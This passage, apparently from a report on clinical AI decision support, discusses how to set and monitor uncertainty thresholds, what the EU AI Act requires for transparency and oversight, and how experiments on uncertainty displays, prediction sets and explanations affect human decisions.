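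Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, reviewed 22 studies and found that many measured accuracy on the cases retained after the uncertain ones were removed. They left the benefit to human-AI teams as a question for future research. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, a demonstration on sleep recordings, used a more relevant measure, the combined accuracy of the clinician and the algorithm after an expert reviewed the segments with high entropy.

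A model's output can still be useful for cases above the threshold, even when its accuracy on them is low. On CT scans of liver tumours, *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) found a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes) of 0.86 in the most certain 80% of patients and 0.51 in the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the area under the curve in the uncertain group was 0.74, which means the model could still rank those patients fairly well. A different cut-off between the two classes might therefore have recovered some useful answers.

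### Checking the threshold in service

A threshold set during development can allow many more errors when later cases differ from those used to set it. MacDonald and colleagues trained four kinds of network on 32 cancer types, then tested them on samples from other sources, including metastatic tumours. On cancer types seen in training, accuracy fell from about 97% to 80–82%.

The researchers chose a threshold that gave a target accuracy on the development data, applied it to the new samples and measured how far accuracy fell. Averaged over targets from 97.5% to 99%, the fall was 9.24% for an ordinary network and 4.28% for the best of three approximate Bayesian versions. A standard measure based on ranking ranged only from 93.25% to 93.67% across the four networks, so it did not reveal this difference. The new samples included cancer types missing from the training data, which the networks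 could not classify correctly. All 40 samples of one such type, a melanoma of the palms, soles and nail beds, were classified as ordinary skin melanoma with very low uncertainty.

The number of alerts can also change. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* set an entropy threshold of 0.51, which flagged the most uncertain 10% of 883 lung nodules from a screening trial. The area under the curve was 0.62 for the flagged nodules and 0.93 for the others. But *Pulmonary nodule risk estimation with deep learning and uncertainty analysis* reports that uncertainty was significantly different in patients from ordinary clinical practice, so the same threshold may not flag 10% of their nodules. A single threshold may not suit every part of one image either. For radiotherapy outlines, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance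 with uncertainty estimation* set a separate threshold for each organ to reach a target sensitivity.

A hospital could check its threshold in three steps:

1. Track the share of outputs that raise an alert. This needs no labels, and a sudden change after a scanner upgrade is a reason to investigate.
2. Have experts re-read a random sample of outputs, including ones without an alert. If staff learn the truth only about flagged cases, they can't see how many errors the detector misses.
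3. Use the sample to re-estimate the error rate, the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate, then recalculate the threshold.

The second step takes the most work. If experts review 300 random outputs that raised no alert and find no errors, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such outputs are wrong. This review is still needed when the alert rate stays constant, because new errors the model makes with high confidence would not change that rate.

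Fixing the threshold may not immediately change how people respond. Marusich and colleagues describe evidence that a system's failures affect trust more than its successes do, and that trust can lag well behind a change in reliability. Staff who learned to ignore the old alerts would need to know that the hospital has changed the threshold and how often the new alerts are right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

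Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that covers many safety-critical uses, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must give the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. For an alert, useful instructions would include the error rate the provider assumed, because the share of alerts that are true depends on that rate.

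Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Neither article prescribes an uncertainty score, a saliency map or a maximum rate of false alerts, so providers have to justify those choices themselves.

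These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components of critical infrastructure. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include the radiologist's software.

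## Choosing a form of uncertainty that fits how people decide

A threshold determines when the radiologist's software raises an alert, but its designers must still choose how it shows uncertainty. It could display a decimal, a coloured light, a band around an estimate or a list of possible diagnoses. The choice should depend on how people reach decisions, because a form that suits someone applying a fixed rule may be useless to someone weighing two diagnoses.

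### How people handle uncertainty at work

*Coping with Uncertainty* (Lipshitz and Strauss, 1997) analysed 102 self-reports of decisions made under uncertainty. People described three types of uncertainty and mostly used a different tactic for each.

| Type of uncertainty | Main tactic | In the radiologist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate understanding of the situation | Reducing the uncertainty, for example by collecting information | The shadow makes no sense, so the radiologist orders another view |
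| Incomplete information | Filling the gap with an assumption | There is no earlier image, so the radiologist assumes that a scar is old |
| Alternatives that look equally good | Weighing pros and cons | Pneumonia and collapsed lung both fit, so the radiologist considers the harm of missing each |

People also suppressed uncertainty by ignoring it or acting on intuition, and forestalled it by preparing for a bad outcome. They wrote these accounts afterwards, so the real decisions may have been less orderly.

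The three types describe obstacles to a decision and don't correspond to the terms aleatoric and epistemic, which describe where a model's uncertainty comes from. For example, blur in an image causes aleatoric uncertainty, but a radiologist could respond by repeating the exposure, assuming that the blur hides nothing important or weighing two diagnoses that both remain possible. A display that splits the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts therefore doesn't show the radiologist which tactic to use.

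Gary Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a faster process, which he found in studies of fire commanders. Experienced commanders rarely compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, which brought a workable response to mind, and they imagined carrying it out before acting. They looked for another response only if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A radiologist who has seen thousands of pneumonias may read a film in much the same way and settle on a diagnosis before looking at the model's probability.

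Other people simplify the decision with a rule. The hospital that sends every flag below 0.70 to a second reader uses a cut-off, and individuals make up their own, such as trusting anything above 0.90. Some round a high probability up to certainty. Others go down a ranked list and accept the first answer that seems good enough, usually the top one.

### What each strategy needs from a display

A category such as "second reading required" tells people directly which side of a cut-off a case falls on, whereas a decimal requires them to remember the cut-off. The categories must cover every score without overlapping. Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, give an example in which green means a score above 0.70, yellow means 0.50 to 0.79 and red means below 0.40. A score of 0.75 would be both green and yellow,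 and a score of 0.45 would have no colour. They also point out that a cut-off on a percentage depends on the number of possible answers. A score of 50% means a tie if there are two answers, but may be well ahead of the rest if there are ten.

Someone who diagnoses by matching patterns already has a diagnosis in mind, and a lower probability gives them no reason to drop it. They need to see the feature that doesn't fit, such as a type of implant missing from the training images. An uncertainty attribution might show them that feature.

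A person comparing options needs to know the probability of the closest alternative. A 0.55 probability of pneumonia means something different if collapsed lung has 0.40 than if nine other findings have 0.05 each. The person also needs to know how much harm a wrong choice could do, which no uncertainty estimate includes.

Someone looking for more information needs to know which measurement would reduce the uncertainty, and by roughly how much. To prepare for a bad outcome, a person needs a range of plausible values, with attention to the worst ones.

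| Strategy | What the person wants to know | Form that should suit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a cut-off | Which side of the line is this case on? | A category tied to an action | "Second reading required" |
| Matching a pattern | Does anything contradict my first impression? | The feature that doesn't fit | An outline around the unfamiliar implant |
| Comparing options | How strong is the rival? | The leading answers with their probabilities | Pneumonia 0.55, collapsed lung 0.30 |
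| Seeking information | What would settle it? | The missing measurement and its likely effect | "A sharper image would probably halve the uncertainty" |
| Preparing for a bad outcome | How bad could it be? | A range with the bad end marked | "Between two and five nurses may be absent" |

All of these matches are hypotheses based on what each strategy involves, and experiments on uncertainty displays support some better than others.

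### Whether case-by-case uncertainty helps at all

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a pilot aid that used a neural network to detect ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane call for nearly opposite responses, so following wrong advice can cause the stall that the pilot is trying to avoid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

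Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the participants were professionals doing a realistic task under time pressure. But the experiment compared updated confidence with a fixed reliability figure, so it doesn't show which form of confidence pilots need.

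Two online experiments found smaller benefits. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to make 40 yes-or-no judgments each, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw the model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction raised accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty raised it a little further, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty, and they took no longer to answer.

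The researchers describe the uncertainty they showed as well calibrated, but their check can't establish that. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. If every copy gives the true answer a probability $q$, the score is

$$B = (1-q)^2$$

This score is above 0.25 exactly when $q$ is below 0.5, which is when the model's answer is wrong. The score therefore separates right from wrong answers almost by definition, even if the stated probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. Calculating it also requires the true answers, which nobody has when deciding.

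In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 people identified plants and animals in 32 photographs. They chose one of six labels, saw an AI system's ranking of the labels and then chose again. For about half of the participants, the ranking also showed each label's probability, with a coloured bar. This group was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the group that saw only the ranking.

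The AI system's top label was correct for 59% of the images, so a participant who always chose it would have been more accurate than the average participant in either group. The probabilities may have helped mainly by leading people to follow the ranking. The standard deviation of accuracy between participants also fell from nine percentage points to five, as we would expect if more people were giving the same answers.

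The main result in both online experiments is accuracy over all cases, which can rise because people accept more of the model's correct answers or because they reject more of its wrong ones. A safety signal has to make people reject more wrong answers, and neither result shows that this happened. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, only seven of the 148 participants who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction.

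In the photograph task, the same display also affected people in opposite ways. Without probabilities, participants who rated their knowledge of animals highly were more confident in their answers than those who rated it low. Showing probabilities made self-described novices more confident and self-described experts less confident, so confidence hardly depended on self-rated knowledge. The pattern for plants was similar but did not meet the researchers' stricter standard of significance. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues suggest that people with little knowledge treat the AI as an expert, while people with more knowledge treat it as a second opinion. Participants rated their own knowledge and did not have to be experts, so a trained radiologist may respond differently.

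### Decimals and traffic lights

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared two ways of showing uncertainty. They asked 104 people to act as customer-service staff and match ten emails to prewritten replies. An AI system ranked eight possible replies to each email. One group saw a decimal beside each reply, and the other saw a green, yellow or red light. The participants knew that the top-ranked reply was right 80% of the time.

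The system was wrong about only two of the ten emails, and both times it ranked the correct reply second. Those two emails produced opposite results.

| Top reply (wrong) | Second reply (right) | Correct with decimals | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

The paper is inconsistent about which email belongs in the first row. With the other possible email, the figure for the lights would be 41 of 51, so the direction of the result would be the same.

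Markus and colleagues attribute the difference to the colours. In the first row, a red light steered people away from the correct reply. In the second, two yellow lights suggested a tie and left the choice to the participant, whereas decimals always put one reply ahead. This fits the idea that people comparing options need to see when two are close. But it doesn't explain the results for the group shown decimals. Nearly all of them chose a reply scored 0.24 over the leading one at 0.50, but a third failed to choose a reply scored 0.43 over the leading one at 0.57, even though those scores were much closer. The first email may have been easier to answer without help.

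The study used two emails in a fixed order, so the effect of the display can't be separated from the difficulty of the text. There was also no group without uncertainty information, so both forms might have helped, or neither. The lights did not make the work feel easier. Participants who saw them rated their workload at 31.9 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for decimals, but the difference was not significant.

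The colours in this experiment indicated a level of confidence, not an action to take. People who decide by a cut-off might do better with a yellow light that means "read the second reply before sending", but the experiment did not test this.

### Dots, frequencies and bands

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested displays for people catching a bus. A quantile dotplot shows the possible arrival times as a fixed number of equally likely dots, so with 50 dots, each represents a 2% chance. A rider willing to miss the bus one time in ten can count five dots from the early end and reach the stop before the sixth. Riders can therefore choose their own cut-off, whereas with an interval the designer chooses it.

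Participants earned or lost money according to when they left. With 50 dots, their expected earnings were 97% of the best possible, about five percentage points more than with no uncertainty information. Cumulative probability curves did nearly as well. Both did better than text, whose results depended on which probability the designer chose to state.

Marusich and colleagues found no such advantage for dotplots. In their second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty as a single value or a distribution, on a needle gauge or a dotplot. Accuracy was practically the same in all four groups.

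The different tasks may explain why. A bus rider chooses from many possible times, and being late is worse than being early, so the shape of the distribution affects the best choice. Participants in the other experiment chose between two answers and aimed only to be correct, so they needed to know which answer was more probable and how far to trust the model, but not the shape of the distribution. A radiologist who only accepts or rejects a flag is more like these participants, but estimating how fast a tumour is growing is more like the bus rider's decision.

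Frequencies, such as "wrong in 3 of 10 similar cases", are often recommended for people who find percentages difficult, but the evidence for using them with AI advice is disputed. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested the format on a skin-cancer screening task. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, say the experiment found more appropriate reliance and less confirmation bias, but Markus and colleagues cite it to support the view that the advantage of frequencies remains inconclusive.

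### Nurses who misread the band

Rollwagen and colleagues tested forecasts with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants and regularly drew up shift plans. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Each participant used a version that showed the forecast as a single line and a version that added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval. A third version, which always came last, also showed how accurate the previous month's forecasts had been.

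When asked which days needed a change to the shift plan, participants scored at least 0.94 with every version, where 1 means they named all the right days and no wrong ones. But with the band, they scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the lowest uncertainty about care, and 0.31 when asked which had the highest uncertainty about absences.

Many participants looked for the peak or trough of the band instead of its width, so they judged days with high forecasts to be uncertain and days with low forecasts to be certain. An information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty, but the mistake persisted. The record of past forecasts helped participants find more of the days with uncertain absences, but their score on the question about care fell to 0.28.

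For a planner, this mistake could be worse than having no band. Suppose the software forecasts four absences on Monday, with a range of three to five, and two on Tuesday, with a range of zero to four. Tuesday is less certain, so it may need a reserve nurse on call, but a planner who looks at the peak would arrange one for Monday.

Of the participants' 44 remarks about the uncertainty display or its explanation, 23 were negative, 16 neutral and five positive. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said the information was of little use to an experienced planner, but also said that high uncertainty about absences would lead to planning a buffer of extra staff. Planning a buffer is the tactic of forestalling, and it depends more on the upper end of the range than on the width of the band.

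Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the single line and 3.94 with the band. Part of this drop may have come from the test itself, because only the versions with a band included the two difficult questions about uncertainty, which participants answered before rating their confidence. The researchers also drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study tested how people read a chart, not the quality of a real forecast. The size of each effect is uncertain because the study included 16 people at one hospital, but the confusion between height and width appeared in both the answers and the interviews.

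Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the static bands with forms such as colour-coded risk categories and written warnings. This fits the idea that people who decide by a cut-off need a category, but they did not test the replacements. Nine participants also wanted explanations with the forecasts. One of them wondered why absences were predictable on some days and not others, which no category would show.

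### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A language model's answer may contain several claims, each with its own uncertainty. Knowing which claim to check would help someone who intends to verify the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether marking the doubtful parts helps with this. They gave 192 people who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, each with a fixed answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

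The researchers split the participants into four equal groups. One group saw no uncertainty estimate, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and the last saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Searched the web | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
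| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the model more often, and the extra agreement was not clearly limited to correct answers. Scoring the reasoning steps reduced checking, even though participants who saw the scores were less confident in their own answers. They followed links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty estimates.

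The result is a problem for the table's row on seeking information. A display that shows where an answer is uncertain could direct people to the right source, but it could also make them feel that the software has already done the checking. One participant in the group with step scores did not verify answers "because I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". In the group with shaded words, however, some people described the shading as a guide to what needed checking.

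The comparison leaves open whether the level of detail, the picture or the quality of the scores changed people's behaviour, because each display used a different picture and the word scores came from a different source than the others. The word scores were the model's probabilities for its own words, which partly reflect choices of phrasing. The other two displays used confidence that the model stated when asked. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that a uniform method would have been unrealistic, since each level of detail needs its own technique. That is reasonable for comparing products, but not for isolating the effect of detail.

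None of the displays showed participants what evidence would settle the question. A message such as "Check the recommended dose for children" is closer to what a person looking for information needs than a word shown in red.

### What a prediction set leaves open

A prediction set lists the competing options, which seems ideal for comparing them. In the earlier conformal example, the list was pneumonia and collapsed lung, built so that 90% of such lists contain the true finding. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this guarantee doesn't determine what the radiologist should do next.

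Someone with no other information can use a calibrated probability to pick the action with the lowest expected loss. A prediction set gives no probabilities for the answers inside it, so the person has to supply a rule for choosing. Hullman and colleagues describe several such rules, which can lead to different choices from the same set.

Suppose a team must choose whether to treat a collapsed lung or pneumonia first. Delaying treatment causes 10 units of harm for a collapsed lung and 3 for pneumonia. If the patient has neither, both choices cause the same harm. Among similar patients, 40% have pneumonia, 10% a collapsed lung, 20% fluid and 30% a normal chest.

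A radiologist who combines the list with these base rates might assign a 90% probability to the listed findings and split it 40 to 10, which gives 72% for pneumonia and 18% for collapsed lung. One who treats the list as a set of equal possibilities would give each 50% and ignore findings that aren't on the list. A cautious radiologist would ignore probabilities and avoid the worst possible loss.

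| Use of the list | Cost of treating pneumonia first | Cost of treating collapsed lung first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine it with base rates | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 | 0.72 × 3 = 2.2 | Pneumonia |
| Split the probability evenly | 0.50 × 10 = 5.0 | 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 | Collapsed lung |
| Avoid the worst loss | 10 | 3 | Collapsed lung |

If the model's probabilities were calibrated, they could determine which condition to treat, but the list omits them. In the earlier example, the software listed every finding with a probability of at least 0.20. A patient with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia and 0.30 for collapsed lung therefore gets the same list as one with 0.78 and 0.20. Treating the collapsed lung is better for the first patient (an expected loss of 1.7, against 3.0 for treating the pneumonia), while treating the pneumonia is better for the second (2.0 against 2.3).

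The best way to use the list is clear for someone who knows only the coverage guarantee and wants to protect against the worst case. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) that this person should choose the action whose worst loss over the list is smallest. This rule may suit medicine, where people often want to avoid disasters. But it can also be too cautious, because a terrible diagnosis on the list determines the action however improbable it is.

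The rule that combines the list with base rates also rests on a misunderstanding, because it treats an average over patients as a 90% probability for this particular list. Hullman and colleagues note that someone who makes this mistake may do better or worse than someone who uses base rates alone.

### How people use prediction sets

Hullman's paper draws on earlier studies to describe how people use prediction sets. In one image-labelling experiment, some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others read the set first and considered only the labels in it. In another study, clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out dangerous conditions before a treatment, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

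Checking their own answers against a list could warn people of their errors, but it is easy to misapply the coverage rate, which is how often the list contains the true answer. Suppose a radiologist's first diagnosis is right in 85% of cases, the list contains the true finding in 90%, and a wrong diagnosis by the radiologist is on the list 30% of the time. If the list's mistakes are unrelated to the radiologist's, 1,000 cases divide as follows.

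| Radiologist's diagnosis | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 765 | 85 |
| Wrong | 45 | 105 |

When the radiologist's diagnosis is missing from the list, it is still right in 85 of 190 cases, or 45%. Someone who takes "90% coverage" to mean that any unlisted answer has at most a 10% chance of being right would give up far too many correct diagnoses. Looking at the case again would be a better response.

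Using the list to limit people's options has a different drawback. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that people label images more accurately when the software lets them choose only from the list. With a 90% list, however, they can't be right more than 90% of the time, because they are certain to be wrong whenever the list omits the correct answer. If the model is confidently wrong, the list may contain only one wrong answer. The restriction would then stop people from disagreeing with the model, and their disagreement is the only protection left.

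Experiments with prediction sets have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with displays of the model's top answer or top few answers. For easy images, the sets gave the same or lower accuracy. They were more helpful for out-of-distribution images, especially when the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. A conformal set is longer when the model's prediction is less certain, so its length may act as a warning.

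Lists may be most useful when there are many possible answers and little time. The image-labelling task had about 1,000 labels, too many for anyone to consider each one. A radiologist who already has three diagnoses in mind gains less from a list of two. An expert who knew exactly how the image related to the diagnosis would gain nothing, because the list contains no information beyond the image.

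The expert may also have information that the model lacks, for example that the patient has just had a chest drain removed. Hullman and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated probability can lead to a worse decision if the expert trusts it over their own information, because the probability is calibrated only for the inputs the model received. Displaying the probability differently doesn't correct this. The software would need the missing fact, or the radiologist would need to know that the model lacked it.

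### Which matches have been tested

The bus experiment comes closest to directly testing whether people decide better when the form of uncertainty matches their strategy. People had to choose a safety margin, and they chose better with a display that made margins easy to count. The nurses needed similar information to set their buffer, but they saw a band, and many misread it.

The evidence for the other matches is less direct:

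- **Cut-offs and categories.** Traffic lights and decimals each did better on one email. The lights were not tied to an action, and nobody recorded whether the participants used cut-offs.
- **Comparing options and rival answers.** Experiments have tested prediction sets, and participants described how they used them. Those descriptions came afterwards, and people chose their own strategy, so a difference in accuracy between strategies could reflect a difference between people.
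- **Seeking information and the source of doubt.** Marking uncertain words did not increase checking, and marking uncertain steps reduced it. Naming the missing measurement is a different form, which these experiments did not include.
- **Matching a pattern and the feature that doesn't fit.** This match is an inference from Klein's account. None of these experiments tested it.

A strong objection to the whole approach is that people don't have a fixed strategy. The same radiologist may recognise one pneumonia at a glance, compare diagnoses for the next patient and fall back on a cut-off at the end of a night shift. Strategy also depends on time, because a pilot with ice on the wings can't seek more information the way someone with plenty of time can order another view. Experience matters too, as one of the nurses thought the uncertainty display would be especially useful to new planners,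 and in the skin-cancer experiment, age and familiarity with statistics affected how well people worked with the AI.

Showing uncertainty can also change how people decide. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed 17 people without special training as they used a model's predictions of house prices. Uncertainty information seemed to make them slow down and reason more analytically, which reduced their reliance on the model. If that holds in other settings, a display designed for quick pattern matching may lead people to stop deciding that way.

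Designers can partly avoid having to guess how each person decides by fixing the procedure. If hospital policy requires a second reading for every flag below 0.70, the software can label those flags "second reading required", which suits the policy however each radiologist thinks. The software can also let radiologists click to see the rival diagnoses and the source of the doubt. But people who are confidently mistaken may never click, as with other support that appears only on request.

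A proper test of the table would vary the display and the strategy separately. Researchers could give some radiologists ten seconds per image and others unlimited time, then show half of each group a category and the other half the rival diagnoses. If matching the display to the strategy matters, the category should help more under time pressure and the rival diagnoses should help more without it. The test would need many images on which the model is wrong, rather than only two cases, as with the emails in the traffic-light experiment.

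An evaluation should also weigh each mistake by its harm. Hullman and colleagues warn that accuracy alone counts all errors equally and penalises reasonable decisions that happen to turn out badly. A radiologist who prioritises possible collapsed lungs may be wrong about most of them and still have made the better choice.

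## Testing whether people decide better with both signals

Most experiments on forms of uncertainty left out explanations, so they can't show whether a radiologist decides better with a probability, a heatmap or both. To find out, researchers have to give people the same decisions with different combinations of the two signals, and include enough wrong outputs to see whether people catch them.

### The basic experiment

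A complete design has five groups, all judging the same images.

| Group | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Person alone | The radiograph |
| Advice | The radiograph and the model's flag |
| Advice and explanation | The same, with a heatmap |
| Advice and uncertainty | The same as the advice group, with a probability |
| Advice and both | The flag, the heatmap and the probability |

Researchers need the person-alone group to tell whether the software helps at all, and they need the advice group to tell how much of that help comes from the flag. The egRUE study had neither group.

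The two signals reinforce each other only if the gain from showing both is larger than the sum of the separate gains. A good result in the last group does not establish this. Suppose the heatmap alone raises accuracy by two percentage points, the probability alone by two, and both together by four. If the experiment can only detect differences of three points or more, only the combination will have a significant effect, even though its gain is just the sum of the other two.

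Researchers also need to know how accurate the AI is on its own. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had raised people's accuracy. In all seven with full figures, the AI alone was more accurate than people who had its help. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. In a task like that, anything that makes people copy the AI more often raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

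Testing whether a warning works also requires cases where the AI is wrong, and some studies include none. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. Its result can't show whether the explanations would have led clinicians to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Confident errors need special attention because they are rare. If 40 radiologists each judge four of them and accept the model's answer half the time, those 160 decisions give a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points. The true margin is wider, because decisions by the same radiologist or about the same image tend to be alike. Adding more wrong outputs would change how the radiologists behave, because people adjust their responses to how often an alarm is true. Radiologists who see an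 error in every second image will be more suspicious than they would be at work. Recruiting more radiologists and keeping the error rate realistic costs more but avoids this problem.

Finally, the participants should be the people who will use the software. Someone who can't read a radiograph has no way to notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong structure.

### What to measure

Accuracy alone can make a persuasive display look like a good warning. Let $\pi$ be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, $a_R$ the rate at which people accept right outputs and $a_W$ the rate at which they accept wrong ones. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, so

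$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\pi)\,a_R + \pi\,(1-a_W)$$

If a display makes people accept every output more readily, raising both acceptance rates by $\delta$, accuracy changes by $(1-2\pi)\,\delta$, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a model that is wrong on 25% of cases, raising both rates by 10 percentage points increases accuracy by five points, even though people accept more wrong answers. Researchers therefore have to report the two rates separately. A safety signal works if it lowers $a_W$ without lowering $a_R$ by much.

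Acceptance is hard to measure because a radiologist who agrees with the model may have reached the same answer independently. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people for their own answer before showing them the model's, so they could count how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. But hospital software often shows its flag straight away, and committing to an answer first may make people more careful.

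Time matters because checking alerts takes staff away from other work, and because a display may improve decisions only by making people look at the image for longer. If so, a hospital could get the same benefit by asking radiologists to take more time.

Many studies ask people how much they trust the system, but trust is a poor substitute for these measures. *Why not both?* (2025), an experiment on salary predictions, asked participants after every decision how much they trusted the model's prediction and how much they had relied on it. When participants switched to the model's answer, their reliance ratings were 66% higher than when they didn't switch, but their trust ratings were only 8% higher. People can follow a model they don't particularly trust because they have no better answer of their own.

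Ratings of usefulness can also be misleading. In one of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 70% of participants who saw expert-written explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group with explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions.

### Experiments with explanations and uncertainty

The strongest claim for combining the signals comes from an online experiment on credit scores. *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2025) compared an AI's recommendations alone, with explanations, with uncertainty information, and with both. Only the combination significantly improved accuracy and trust. It also had positive spillover effects, which probably means participants did better when they later worked without the AI.

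In their preregistered plan, Schauer and Schnurr aimed for 150 people in each of the four groups. Participants saw six facts about each applicant, such as income and outstanding debt, and rated the applicant's credit as poor, standard or good. They did this alone, then with the AI, then alone again. In the last phase, they could hand the decisions over to the AI. The explanations were SHAP charts showing how much each fact contributed to the AI's rating, and the certainty scores came from Monte Carlo dropout. The AI was correct about 71% of the time.

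The result is promising but not yet strong evidence. The abstract reports a significant gain but not its size. The plan was to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 10% chance of a false positive in each comparison instead of the usual 5%. Even at that lenient level, 150 people per group are enough only for a one-sided test, which assumes that the display can't do harm. A two-sided test would need almost 200. As in the example of the two-point gains, a significant effect for only the combination doesn't prove that the combination beats uncertainty estimates alone.

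*Why not both?* also tests whether the combination helps, and reaches a different conclusion. The study had 112 participants according to its methods section, but 120 according to its abstract. They predicted whether each of 16 people earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw its confidence, and a third also saw how often the model correctly identified people in each income class. The fourth saw all of this plus SHAP explanations.

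Showing confidence was enough to raise participants' accuracy above the model's 75%, and adding explanations didn't raise it further. Explanations did improve understanding. After the task, 64.3% of the explanations group could name the feature that had mattered most for a particular person, while nobody in the other groups could. But the participants with explanations were no better at judging whether a prediction was wrong. The test had only two questions of this kind, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

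The experiment also suggests that explanations can do harm when the participant and the model are both confident. In these cases, seeing the model's output slightly lowered accuracy, and the drop was statistically significant only in the group with explanations. Errors are most dangerous here because neither the participant's own doubt nor the model's uncertainty estimate prompts a second check.

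Switches to the model's answer were also correct less often in the explanations group (59%) than in the prediction-only group (70%). Because the task was yes-or-no, about four in ten switches with explanations replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The groups were not fully comparable either. People in the explanations group had to pass a short test on reading the charts before taking part, so they may have been more able or attentive than the others. They were already more accurate than two of the other groups before they saw any help. This difference could make explanations seem to improve understanding more than they do, and it left less room for accuracy to rise.

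Bansal and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They recruited 1,626 online workers, but many failed the screening, leaving about 100 per group. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and in the third they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, which left room for each to correct the other. All the groups that saw explanations also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment measured what explanations add to a probability.

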